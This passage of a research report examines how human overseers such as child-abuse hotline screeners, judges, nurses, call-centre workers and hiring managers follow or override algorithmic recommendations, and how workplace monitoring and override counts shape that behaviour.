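Angèle Christin found similar behaviour in criminal courts. Her *Algorithms in practice* compares legal professionals with web journalists and describes how both groups reduced the effect of algorithms on their work through foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. Brayne and Christin later combined their research and concluded that resistance was strongest where managers also used an algorithm to monitor staff. Some people entered or altered data in ways that made the system useless, a tactic known as data obfuscation.

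This conclusion appears to conflict with the evidence from Allegheny, but the police and the hotline staff had different things to lose and different ways to respond. The Los Angeles officers had a union that could get the tracking switched off. The hotline workers faced a count that already existed. It was fairly obvious which way management wanted that count to move, and workers could easily move it by agreeing with a few more scores.

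### Judges who ignored the tool without being watched

If surveillance were the main cause of resistance, unmonitored professionals should be fairly willing to use a tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) provides a test of this. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and state Sentencing Commission staff, about a risk tool the courts had introduced in July 2020.

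The tool adds up points for things like age and past convictions to estimate whether someone will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. The judge never sees the score. For defendants at low or high risk, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a report on their background. For everyone else it reads "NA".

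Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Several judges did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe their county used such a tool.

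Judges had practical reasons to ignore the tool. Many had already decided when to order background reports, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. A report can also take 60 days or more, and the defendant may have to wait in jail during that time. Activists and lawyers had earlier persuaded the commission to remove the most controversial parts of the tool, including the risk scores, which left judges with very little information.

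Pruss found that fear of surveillance largely didn't explain the judges' behaviour, because managers were not using the tool to monitor them. The judges objected to the tool mainly because it did not help them. Some also disliked limits on their discretion, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and a slight majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the justice system.

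The judges resisted the algorithm without any surveillance, so people can resist for other reasons. But surveillance may still have an effect, since Pruss had no monitored judges to compare them with. Brayne and Christin's explanation could hold in workplaces where managers use the tool to watch people.

Many of the judges had never read the recommendation, so their decisions should not be counted as overrides made after careful thought. A judge who didn't know the tool existed might still match its advice by ordering a background report for her own reasons, and a log would record this as agreement.

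### Does professional standing explain who complies?

The groups for which there is evidence about both monitoring and its consequences differed in several ways at once.

| | Who could see whether they followed the tool | What happened if they didn't | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline staff | An analytics team that counted overrides of high scores | A written explanation and discussion at monthly meetings | Overrode some high scores and accepted others against their own judgement |
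| Los Angeles patrol officers | Commanders, through minutes that officers reported themselves | Sometimes an argument with a captain | Mostly trusted their own knowledge, but sometimes went to the boxes |
| Pennsylvania judges | No manager used the tool to monitor them | Nothing | Almost all ignored it |

Differences in standing and job security fit this pattern reasonably well. An elected judge has little to fear from leaving a box on a form blank, and a police union can bargain over tracking. Hotline workers have less independence, and some gave in. Insurance case managers whose employer sets a target for following an algorithm may be in an even weaker position.

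But the table fits another explanation at least as well. Judges could ignore their tool by doing nothing, and officers could ignore theirs by not visiting a box. At the hotline, a report that scored 18 or more went forward by default, and only an override required extra work. Perhaps hotline workers complied more because their employer had made compliance the easiest option. If the judges had needed to write a paragraph each time they ignored the tool, they might have ordered more reports.

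Seniority did not protect hotline staff from the pressure. Supervisors were among those who described it, and all four had held their positions for at least five years. This makes sense because they made the final decision and had to complete the override. As far as the interviews show, they had no reason to expect dismissal. The worker quoted earlier feared being accused of not using the tool. An employer may not need to threaten anyone's job to change some decisions.

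The studies are too small to separate standing from these other influences. Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% took part. Some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so use may have been even lower than she found. In Allegheny, the researchers removed the identifying codes from the most sensitive quotations to protect the workers, so readers cannot tell how many people described agreeing against their own judgement.

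Interviews can also overstate or understate a tool's influence. The screener who denied ever following the score, and then followed it in front of the researchers, is a reason to distrust people's accounts of their own independence. Workers who dislike a tool might exaggerate the pressure to use it, while others may not want to admit that they approved an investigation they thought unnecessary. Monitored people may also be careful about what they tell a stranger. According to an LSE Impact Blog review (2020) of Brayne's later book, sworn officers were more likely than civilian analysts to stop talking openly in formal interviews.

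The interviews are good evidence that an override count can lead experienced people to approve recommendations they disagree with. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, or how much of the effect comes from the count rather than the form or the fear of being blamed for a hurt child. A county could learn more about the count's effect by suspending the monthly count for half of its teams and keeping the tool, the form and the staff the same.

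## Surveys of monitoring and of pressure to follow AI

Interviews with 13 people at one county hotline cannot show how many overseers work under similar conditions. Large surveys can measure how common workplace tracking is, but few include questions about whether people go along with software they disagree with. Trade unions that campaign on the issue conducted most of the surveys that come closest.

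### How common tracking is

The largest recent survey of workers covers 70,316 people of working age in all 27 EU countries. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre designed it, and Ipsos interviewed people by phone between October 2024 and January 2025. Ipsos dialled random mobile numbers, so the sample doesn't depend on who belongs to a union or notices a link online.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Interviewers asked employees to answer "to your knowledge", with questions such as "Are your keystrokes, screen, or document usage monitored by your employer?" The table gives the EU averages for the practices most relevant to office work.

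| Practice | Share of workers who report it |
|---|---|
| Employer automatically records working hours | 37% |
| Employer records entry, exit or movement, for instance with swipe cards | 36% |
| Employer monitors internet use | 14% |
| Employer monitors calls or emails | 12% |
| Employer monitors keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% |
| Software allocates shifts or hours | 24% |
| Software allocates tasks | 21% |
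| Software awards points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Software ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Software gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |

The most common kinds of tracking reveal almost nothing about an overseer's decisions. A swipe card records when the claims reviewer arrived but not whether she opened the hospital file. The closest match to her supervisor's dashboard is the ranking that 12% of workers report, but the survey did not cover what the rankings were based on, which could be sales, speed or agreement with an AI.

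Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also looked at which practices occur together. About 9% of workers had both their computer activity monitored and their performance evaluated by software, most often in finance and insurance, the reviewer's industry. This combination had no clear link to worse working conditions, but the 2% of workers who faced every kind of monitoring and algorithmic management reported more stress and less autonomy. These findings don't measure the quality of oversight, since a reviewer who approves everything may still have good working conditions.

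The true figures could be higher than the table suggests, because workers can't report monitoring they don't know about. Only about half of those who said they were monitored had heard about it from their employer. In *Algorithmic Management*, Holubová (2022) surveyed 1,395 workers. A third knew that their workplace used algorithmic management, a third believed it did not, and the rest didn't know. But an overseer's beliefs probably affect her decisions more than the employer's actual practice does. A count of overrides can't deter her if she doesn't know about it, and the hotline staff felt pressure from a limit on overrides that nobody had confirmed.

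Surveys of narrower groups give higher figures. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), based on a survey of more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries, found that 76% of workers in sectors like warehousing and telemarketing experienced some algorithmic management. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes a survey of online platform workers in which three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance. Neither survey gives a good estimate for hospitals or insurance offices.

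### What managers say about their own software

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed employers instead. For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), Ipsos interviewed 6,047 mid-level managers by phone between June and August 2024. The managers worked at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States.

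The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on interviews with managers about 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the US, 90% of firms had at least one kind, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had ten or more. In the European countries, 67% of firms had monitoring tools, but only 35% had tools for evaluating workers. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software that sanctioned poor performance and 23% had software that rewarded good performance.

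These figures look much higher than those from the worker survey. In Germany, for example, 78% of firms had some algorithmic management, but only 11% of workers said that software ranked them against colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. The OECD counts a firm if it uses any of the 15 tools, including one that only records working time, even in a single department. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues criticise this definition for combining fairly harmless timekeeping with intrusive surveillance.

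Some of these managers are overseers themselves, since they decide whether to act when software rates an employee poorly. About 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But 27% reported trouble following the software's logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

Neither problem shows that managers defer. A manager who can't understand a rating may ignore it, and one who doesn't know who will be blamed may either accept or reject it. The OECD gives no figures on how often managers rejected their software's recommendations or whether their superiors tracked those rejections.

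Several newer publications use the same worker interviews from 2024 and 2025, including *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) and a set of country profiles by Suarez-Vergne, Hemmert and colleagues (2026). The OECD planned to repeat its separate surveys on AI's effects on workers and employers in 2026. The monitoring figures may still be fairly accurate, but those on AI use are almost certainly out of date. In the EU survey, 30% of workers had used an AI tool for their job in the previous year, mostly chatbots and probably often on their own initiative. A worker who uses a chatbot to translate an email, for example, is not overseeing AI in the way that the claims reviewer is.

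### Nurses who disagree with a score

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, came closer to asking about overrides. It surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to calculate patient acuity (how ill or fragile a patient is) and predict how many hours of nursing care the patient would need. Of these, 69% said the software's measurement did not match their own assessment.

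The union also asked whether nurses could change the software's output. Where hospitals used devices that capture images and sounds to assess things like pain or wounds, 29% of nurses said they could not change the result. Where hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not.

These percentages apply only to nurses whose employers used each kind of tool, but people often omit that limit when they repeat the figures. *Risky Business*, in the union's own magazine, gives 29% as the share of nurses who could not override AI software in general. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) applies the 69% disagreement figure to all the nurses surveyed, although it covers only half of them and so represents about 35% of the total.

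The union did not say how it invited members to the survey or how many declined. It was campaigning for an immediate pause on new AI in health care, and nurses who disliked the software had more reason to respond. The survey is good evidence that many nurses disagree with these scores and that some cannot change them, but weak evidence of how common either problem is among all US nurses.

A score that nobody can edit is a different problem from a score that people are afraid to edit. In the incentive model, it prevents an override instead of just discouraging it, so removing a dashboard wouldn't help. The nurse may still be able to act on her own judgement at the bedside, but that is harder when the score determines staffing, because she can't give a patient hours of care that the hospital hasn't scheduled. The union didn't report how many nurses could correct the acuity score.

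In May 2026 the Massachusetts Nurses Association, another union, released a survey of roughly 480 working nurses, again without publishing how it recruited them. According to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026), 38% said their facility used AI, up from about 18% a year earlier, and eight in ten had received no training on it. About 81% worried about being held legally responsible if AI-generated advice harmed a patient.

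That worry should make nurses more willing to reject advice, but the survey apparently had no question about whether they also feared blame for ignoring a correct warning. Many of the 81% were also probably imagining the situation, since fewer than half of the nurses reported any AI where they worked.

### Call-centre workers and adherence scores

Call centres combine AI guidance with monitoring of whether workers follow it. Software monitors a call and gives the worker a script, then scores how closely she followed it and sends the result to a manager.

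The Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members in 2023 with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities. Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, summarises the results without percentages in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, a statement to US senators. Most respondents said that automated feedback increased their stress, and most did not think it improved customer service. But AI tools that helped them find product information were associated with higher job satisfaction.

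Salaam also reports members' complaints that the prompts often recommend a wrong solution that may break company policy, so workers can face discipline for following the software. If a worker also loses marks for leaving the script, she can be punished either way. She may then follow the prompt because the adherence score records every departure, while the company notices only some of the bad advice. Salaam doesn't report how many workers faced this choice or what they did.

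The Markup found a similar conflict in interviews with seven current and former nurses who have worked on Kaiser Permanente's advice line in California. The nurses said managers gave them monthly performance scores and routinely criticised calls longer than 15 minutes. Pa Vue, who had represented colleagues in performance meetings, said she had seen nurses get lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations. Her own score once fell because she repeated advice to a patient whose symptoms worried her.

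If Vue's account is right, Kaiser was penalising overrides as well as slow calls. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance, and says its tools support quality assurance and have human oversight. The nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract in which AI was a likely issue, so both sides had an interest in how the story was reported. The nurses' contact with a patient ends with the call, so they could not say whether the pressure had harmed patients, and they rarely learn whether an override was correct.

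The consequences of a score may matter as much as its content. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some employers that used AI assessments of calls only for coaching and others that also used them in performance evaluations. Workers who received the assessments as coaching could adopt the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. Evaluations often lacked the context that would have explained why a worker departed from the suggestions.

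### Whether monitoring improves work at all

Pooled evidence gives little support for the idea that monitoring makes people work better overall, a benefit that might lead an employer to accept some lost overrides. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, led a 2022 meta-analysis that combined the results of many earlier studies, covering more than 23,000 people in laboratories and workplaces, including call centres, offices and police patrols. It found no correlation between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. Monitoring of every type tended to increase stress. Workers who understood how the monitoring worked and what the data were for had a greater sense of fairness and were more satisfied with their jobs.

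Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, reached a similar conclusion about performance in a 2025 review. He thinks people may work harder for a short time but then get used to being watched. He found that even body cameras do not seem to change how police officers behave in the long term.

An average effect of zero could combine cases where monitoring helps, as in the cockpit experiment, with cases where it does harm, as in the image-labelling experiment. The measured effect also depends heavily on how a study defines performance. A reviewer who stops checking files will clear more claims, which would count as an improvement in a study that measured her output.

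A 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork suggests that how an employer explains a relaxation of monitoring affects productivity. Top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when the employer let them turn off monitoring software without saying why, but not when it presented the same freedom as a reward for their good work.

The experiment in which monitored employees cheated more suggests that tracking can backfire and increase rule-breaking. Ravid also notes that people find workarounds, such as occasionally tapping a keyboard while reading a book.

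### The missing questions

The surveys cover different parts of the problem, and none of their published results connects all of them.

| Survey | Being monitored | Disagreeing with software | What people did when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU workers | Yes | No | No |
| OECD managers | Yes, as tools their firms use | Only whether they could follow its logic | No |
| National Nurses United | No | Yes | Only whether they could change the result |
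| Massachusetts nurses | No | No | No |
| US call-centre workers | Yes | Members' complaints, without figures | No |

Combining rows can't show how many people approve recommendations they think are wrong. If 12% of workers appear on a leaderboard and 69% of some group of nurses disagree with a score, multiplying the two percentages doesn't give that figure, because the workers on leaderboards may have no recommendations to review and the nurses may not be ranked on one.

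A better survey would first identify people who review software's recommendations as part of their job. It could then ask them three questions:

1. The last time you thought a recommendation was wrong, what did you do? (Rejected it, accepted it, changed the information until the recommendation changed, passed it to someone else, or this has never happened.)
2. If you accepted it, what was the main reason? (I wasn't sure enough, I had no time to check, the system wouldn't let me change it, or I thought rejecting it would count against me.)
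3. Which of these does your employer record about you, and has anyone raised it with you? (How often you agree with the system, how fast you work, how often your decisions turn out to be right, how much you use the system, or where you are and how you move.)

The first question separates overrides from deference and gaming. The second is needed because a reviewer who drops a weak suspicion isn't necessarily giving in to pressure. With the third, researchers could compare overseers whose employers count agreement with those whose employers check accuracy.

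Adding these questions to an existing survey would be fairly cheap. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues analysed AI use with usable answers from 42,433 workers. If only one in 50 reviewed recommendations, the questions would reach about 850 overseers, chosen at random rather than through a union or an employer.

Some overseers would not admit to an interviewer that they rubber-stamp recommendations. Researchers often handle sensitive topics with a list experiment, which estimates how common a behavior is without asking anyone to admit to it directly. Half the respondents hear four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half hear the same four plus "I have approved a recommendation that I believed was wrong". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people have done it.

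A survey of this kind would not detect automation bias, because an overseer who never notices the software's mistakes will truthfully answer that she has never disagreed with it. It would also have trouble establishing cause. An employer may start counting overrides because its staff already reject many recommendations, which would make counting appear to encourage overrides. Interviewing the same people again a year later, after some of their employers had started counting, would help show whether the counting or the overrides came first.

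## Records of overrides in deployed systems

Many systems log each recommendation and what the overseer did about it, so researchers don't have to rely on what overseers say they do. The override rate is the easiest number to calculate from these logs, but even a team that overrides at random can have a rate that looks normal.

Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and two teams each override 50 of its recommendations, so both have an override rate of 5%. One team overrides exactly the 50 errors and gets every case right. The other chooses its 50 at random. On average, it corrects 2.5 errors and reverses 47.5 correct recommendations, so it gets 905 cases right, 45 fewer than if it had accepted every recommendation.

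*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city, where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial and recommends release or detention. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the rest, so someone monitoring only override rates could not have identified them.

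Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants that strict judges detain, so their cases help fill in the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges did not look worse just for being lenient. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The estimate depends on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, though several methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

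The better judges seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

### Wrong scores at the child-abuse hotline

A software fault at the Allegheny County hotline let researchers see how staff treated bad recommendations. After the risk-scoring tool launched in August 2016, its database queries sometimes returned zeros for information that was on file, so the screen displayed the wrong score. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could open the underlying records and see the correct information.

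*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones for 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, reports with the same score would have gone forward equally often whether or not it was correct.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. They rejected 34% of all the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory to screen in, and 43% of those it flagged by mistake, even though every rejection needed approval. The other 57% of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation.

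Investigators' later decisions suggest that staff had often noticed real problems. Investigators never see the score. Among screened-in reports in the 11–15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others.

The main difficulty is defining a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues called a score wrong if it differed from the one the model produced when they re-ran it later. Most of the serious differences probably came from the fault, but some came from changes in the case, such as the county identifying a different person as the perpetrator. The corrected score may therefore include information nobody had when the call came in. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to whether a child is safe.

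The same records show that staff did respond to the tool. Before its launch, they screened in 58% of the reports it would have flagged as mandatory. Afterwards they screened in 71% of such reports, while their overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%.

### What workers did to the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They assumed it would have screened in every report scoring 15 or more, the threshold for its "high risk" label. The table shows the share of children screened in, excluding reports on which staff had no choice.

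| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers using the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone, same period (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers screened in about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children than the hypothetical policy would have. Some told the researchers they made allowances for biased reporting. Others said they never considered race, but thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families.

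Workers had a smaller gap than the tool, but their decisions were not necessarily more accurate. Judged by the outcomes the tool was trained to predict, it would have been right about 51% of the time, and workers were right about 46.5% of the time. This comparison is shaky too, because workers were mostly not trying to predict those outcomes. The size of the gap also depends on the cutoff. Workers had the smaller gap at every cutoff between 10 and 20, but a cutoff of 15 gives the second-largest gap in that range.

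The software fault may also account for some of the drop in the racial gap from 20 points to 9, but the published figures don't show how much. Cheng and colleagues calculated the tool-only policy from corrected scores, while workers saw faulty ones for most of the period. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the displayed scores were too high more often for white children and too low more often for Black children. A worker who always followed the displayed scores would therefore have produced a smaller racial gap than the corrected tool.

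### Newer staff followed the score more closely

Cheng and Chouldechova mainly wanted to know whether experience mattered. They divided the hotline's 76 screeners into 11 senior staff, who had done the job before the tool existed; 16 junior staff, who started after its launch; and 49 temporary workers. Their data cover 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019.

Other things being equal, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance that a report would go forward by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and about 1.1 for junior screeners. A report that scored 15 would therefore be more likely to go forward than a similar one that scored 10, by about 4 percentage points with a senior screener and 5.5 with a junior one. The difference between senior and junior screeners is small but statistically significant.

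Junior staff may rely on the score more because they never learned to do the job without it. If so, staff turnover could slowly make a team more deferential. But the temporary workers followed the score no more closely than senior staff did, which complicates this explanation. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave harder cases to experienced people, which could make senior staff look more independent than they are.

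Junior staff followed the score more closely but were not noticeably worse at catching its mistakes. All three groups were more likely, by similar amounts, to screen in a report when its displayed score was too low. None did much to correct scores that were too high. The study has no reliable measure of whether a child was in danger, so it can't show which group made better decisions.

### Did staff feel pressure and resist it anyway?

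In interviews, hotline staff said that a monthly count of overrides sometimes led them to approve reports against their own judgement. This account seems hard to reconcile with records in which they rejected about a third of the mandatory flags.

Timing may be part of the answer, because pressure could have built up between the period the records cover and the interviews. De-Arteaga and colleagues' records end in December 2017. The interviews took place in July 2021, when workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

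Both accounts could also be true of the same month. A supervisor who overrides the ten flags she is surest are wrong, but defers on five others she also disagrees with, will have a healthy override rate, and her overrides will be better than random. The county's records can't identify those five deferrals because they don't include what she privately thought.

The approval rule can't fully explain the pattern of corrections. Staff often corrected scores that were too low, which only required a screener to recommend an investigation. They corrected scores that were too high much less often. If the report was flagged, that correction required a supervisor to override the tool, which may have discouraged it. But staff also left most of the excessive scores below the flag uncorrected, even though those needed no special approval. They may have found excessive scores harder to recognise, or they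 may have worried more about leaving a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services discussed both the override records and the pressure screeners reported in an April 2024 research review. It took the records as a sign that staff use the tool with caution, and discussed the reported pressure separately, in a part about how screeners think the county uses the tool. The county runs the tool and has an interest in defending it. Pressure on screeners can be real even if it doesn't show up in the average override rate.

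The review also describes a newer rule that could help measure the effect of paperwork and defaults. If a report scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software now selects "screen out" by default, and a supervisor has to override it to start an investigation. Reports that score 12 should be very similar to those that score 13, so if staff investigate far fewer of the 12s, the default and its label are probably changing decisions. This comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the monthly count, because that count covers the whole office.

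Estimates of the override rate for the mandatory flag vary. Cheng and colleagues give 21%, the county's review gives about a quarter, De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34%, and Cheng and Chouldechova's imply 37%. These sources cover overlapping periods at the same office, but they differ in whether they count children or reports and in which cases they leave out. A supervisor told to keep overrides under 30% could therefore pass or fail depending on how the rate is calculated, even if every decision stayed the same.

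### Judges facing an election

The Allegheny records don't provide a comparison between staff under more and less scrutiny. Elections provide one for judges, because only some of the judges in a court face voters in a given year.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied the effect of public attention on bail decisions. According to its appendix, the data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017. The study compared how their decisions changed around the election with how the other 38 judges' decisions changed over the same months.

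Just before the election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues concluded that electoral scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

In terms of the earlier incentive model, an election makes it riskier for a judge to override a recommendation to detain, but does little to change the risk of following it. If a judge rejects the recommendation and the defendant then commits a violent crime, an opponent can put the case in an advertisement. If the judge follows it and a harmless defendant spends two months in jail, voters will probably never hear about it.

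This matters because judges in that court released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and these releases made up more than half of all their overrides.

The study's main weakness is that it can't distinguish deference to the algorithm from general toughness. A judge who wants to seem strict before an election will detain more high-risk defendants whether or not she cares what the algorithm recommends. Also, only 17 judges were up for re-election, so the study could have failed to detect a modest change in crime or missed court dates.

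Evidence from Kentucky suggests that recommendations themselves affect judges' decisions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which some decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation and others did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may reduce judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has an excuse if it goes wrong.

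That effect applies to borderline cases and does not show that judges generally follow the tools' advice. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk tools had little or no effect on overall incarceration, even though they recommended less of it for many defendants. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice.

Judges became more likely to order detention before an election, and judges in Kentucky became more lenient when the tool recommended leniency. Both groups may have been choosing the decision that was easier to defend. If so, more scrutiny would not necessarily make the claims reviewer agree with the software more often. She might agree more often with recommendations that her supervisor is unlikely to question, and less often with the rest.

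### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Companies that can measure how employees' overrides turned out may decide to allow fewer. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it.

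After the firms introduced the test, their records covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception, which is close to an override, whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They judged the results mainly by how long people stayed in the job, because the typical worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for several weeks of training.

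The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Managers who made more exceptions to the ratings hired people who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar applicants. These managers might have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, but the study found no sign of this where the firms measured output per hour.

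The records don't include job offers, which is a serious gap. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire appears in the data as an exception, even though the manager didn't choose to make one. A manager might also make exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues tried to adjust for both problems, but nobody randomly gave some managers more freedom than others.

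The study suggests that many of these managers had too much confidence in their own judgement, but it doesn't show what an agreement target would do, because the managers it measured were free to ignore the test. A target would change which overrides they made. In the incentive model, overseers give up the overrides they feel least sure about and keep the rest. This helps only if the overrides they feel surest about are also the best ones, and Hoffman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that. Managers could also get around a target by persuading an applicant to retake the test.

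The firms had a reasonably clear outcome for each hire within a few months, something the Allegheny hotline mostly lacked. They could have told each manager how long their exceptions stayed compared with other hires. That would measure the accuracy of overrides instead of their number, although the score would be very noisy for a manager who hires only a few people a year.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

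In professional tennis, officials decide first and a machine can overrule them, which reverses the usual arrangement. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call. The Hawk-Eye camera system would then show on a large screen where the ball had landed, so everyone in the stadium could see whether the official had been wrong.

Tennis umpires' records are unusually good evidence of how people behave when they know someone may check their accuracy, although umpires do not oversee Hawk-Eye. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed whether or not anyone challenged the call, and at some tournaments it did so before players could challenge at all. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used these recordings in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* to compare 109 men's singles matches without review with 589 that had it.

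| Officials' first calls | Change under review |
|---|---|
| Ball up to 20 mm outside the line, wrongly called in | +8.6 percentage points |
| Ball up to 20 mm inside the line, wrongly called out | −4.1 percentage points |
| All mistakes within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

Hawk-Eye review had a clearer effect on which mistakes officials made than on how many. The rules of tennis may explain why. When Hawk-Eye corrects a wrong "in" call, that usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after a correction the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and a player may well object. An official who wants to avoid an argument is therefore safer calling a close ball in.

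*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an early version of the study, reported that umpires made fewer mistakes after review began. The November 2026 version finds no clear change in overall accuracy. This finding still counts against the worry that umpires would get careless because a machine was there to correct them.

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and better cameras or different players could have arrived at the same time. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they observed both with and without review, the shift was still fairly large, but the estimate was less precise. They also found a change within matches, which differences between tournaments can't easily explain. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials' next close calls moved away from the mistake they had just made, especially if it was a wrong "out".

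For the first couple of years, umpires' employers did not use Hawk-Eye data to evaluate them, and television replays had already exposed some of their mistakes to the public. The prospect of an immediate, public reversal seems to have been enough to change their calls.

Almog and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of a second case, Major League Baseball's new challenge system for balls and strikes. One found that umpires shifted their judgements within games when challenges came mostly from one side, and the other found that they adjusted briefly after overturned calls.

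An employer who audits an overseer's accuracy should look at each kind of error separately. If the threat of appeals leads the claims reviewer to pay more doubtful claims, her total number of errors could stay the same, and a combined accuracy score would not show the change.

### Changing the recommendation

An employer can also affect overrides without changing how it monitors workers. Almog and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kawaguchi that ran a field experiment with a retail business, in which some workers followed an algorithm's advice much more than others did. Workers followed the advice more when the algorithm took their own forecasts into account.

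The drop in overrides could mean that the advice got better, that it moved closer to what workers already wanted to do, or that workers liked having a say. Only the first would necessarily improve decisions. To test the effect of monitoring itself, a retailer could keep the algorithm the same and randomly assign managers to one of two kinds of feedback: a monthly figure for how often they agreed with the algorithm, or the amount of money their overrides had made or lost. If the first group overrode less without earning more, and the second group's overrides became more profitable, that would be good evidence that the choice of measure affects how managers use overrides.

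### Very low override rates and one-sided forms

Some public offices have override rates close to zero. Officials at Polish job centres reportedly changed fewer than one in 100 of the profiles that a computer assigned to unemployed people. These profiles affected what help each person could get.

A rate that low is more informative than 5%, because it puts a low ceiling on how many errors the officials could have caught. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, officials who changed 1% of all profiles caught at most a fifth of the errors, even if every change was correct. But this calculation requires the computer's error rate, and it's not obvious what the right profile for an unemployed person would be. Like any override rate, this one also can't be used to distinguish trust in the computer from haste, fear or gaming.

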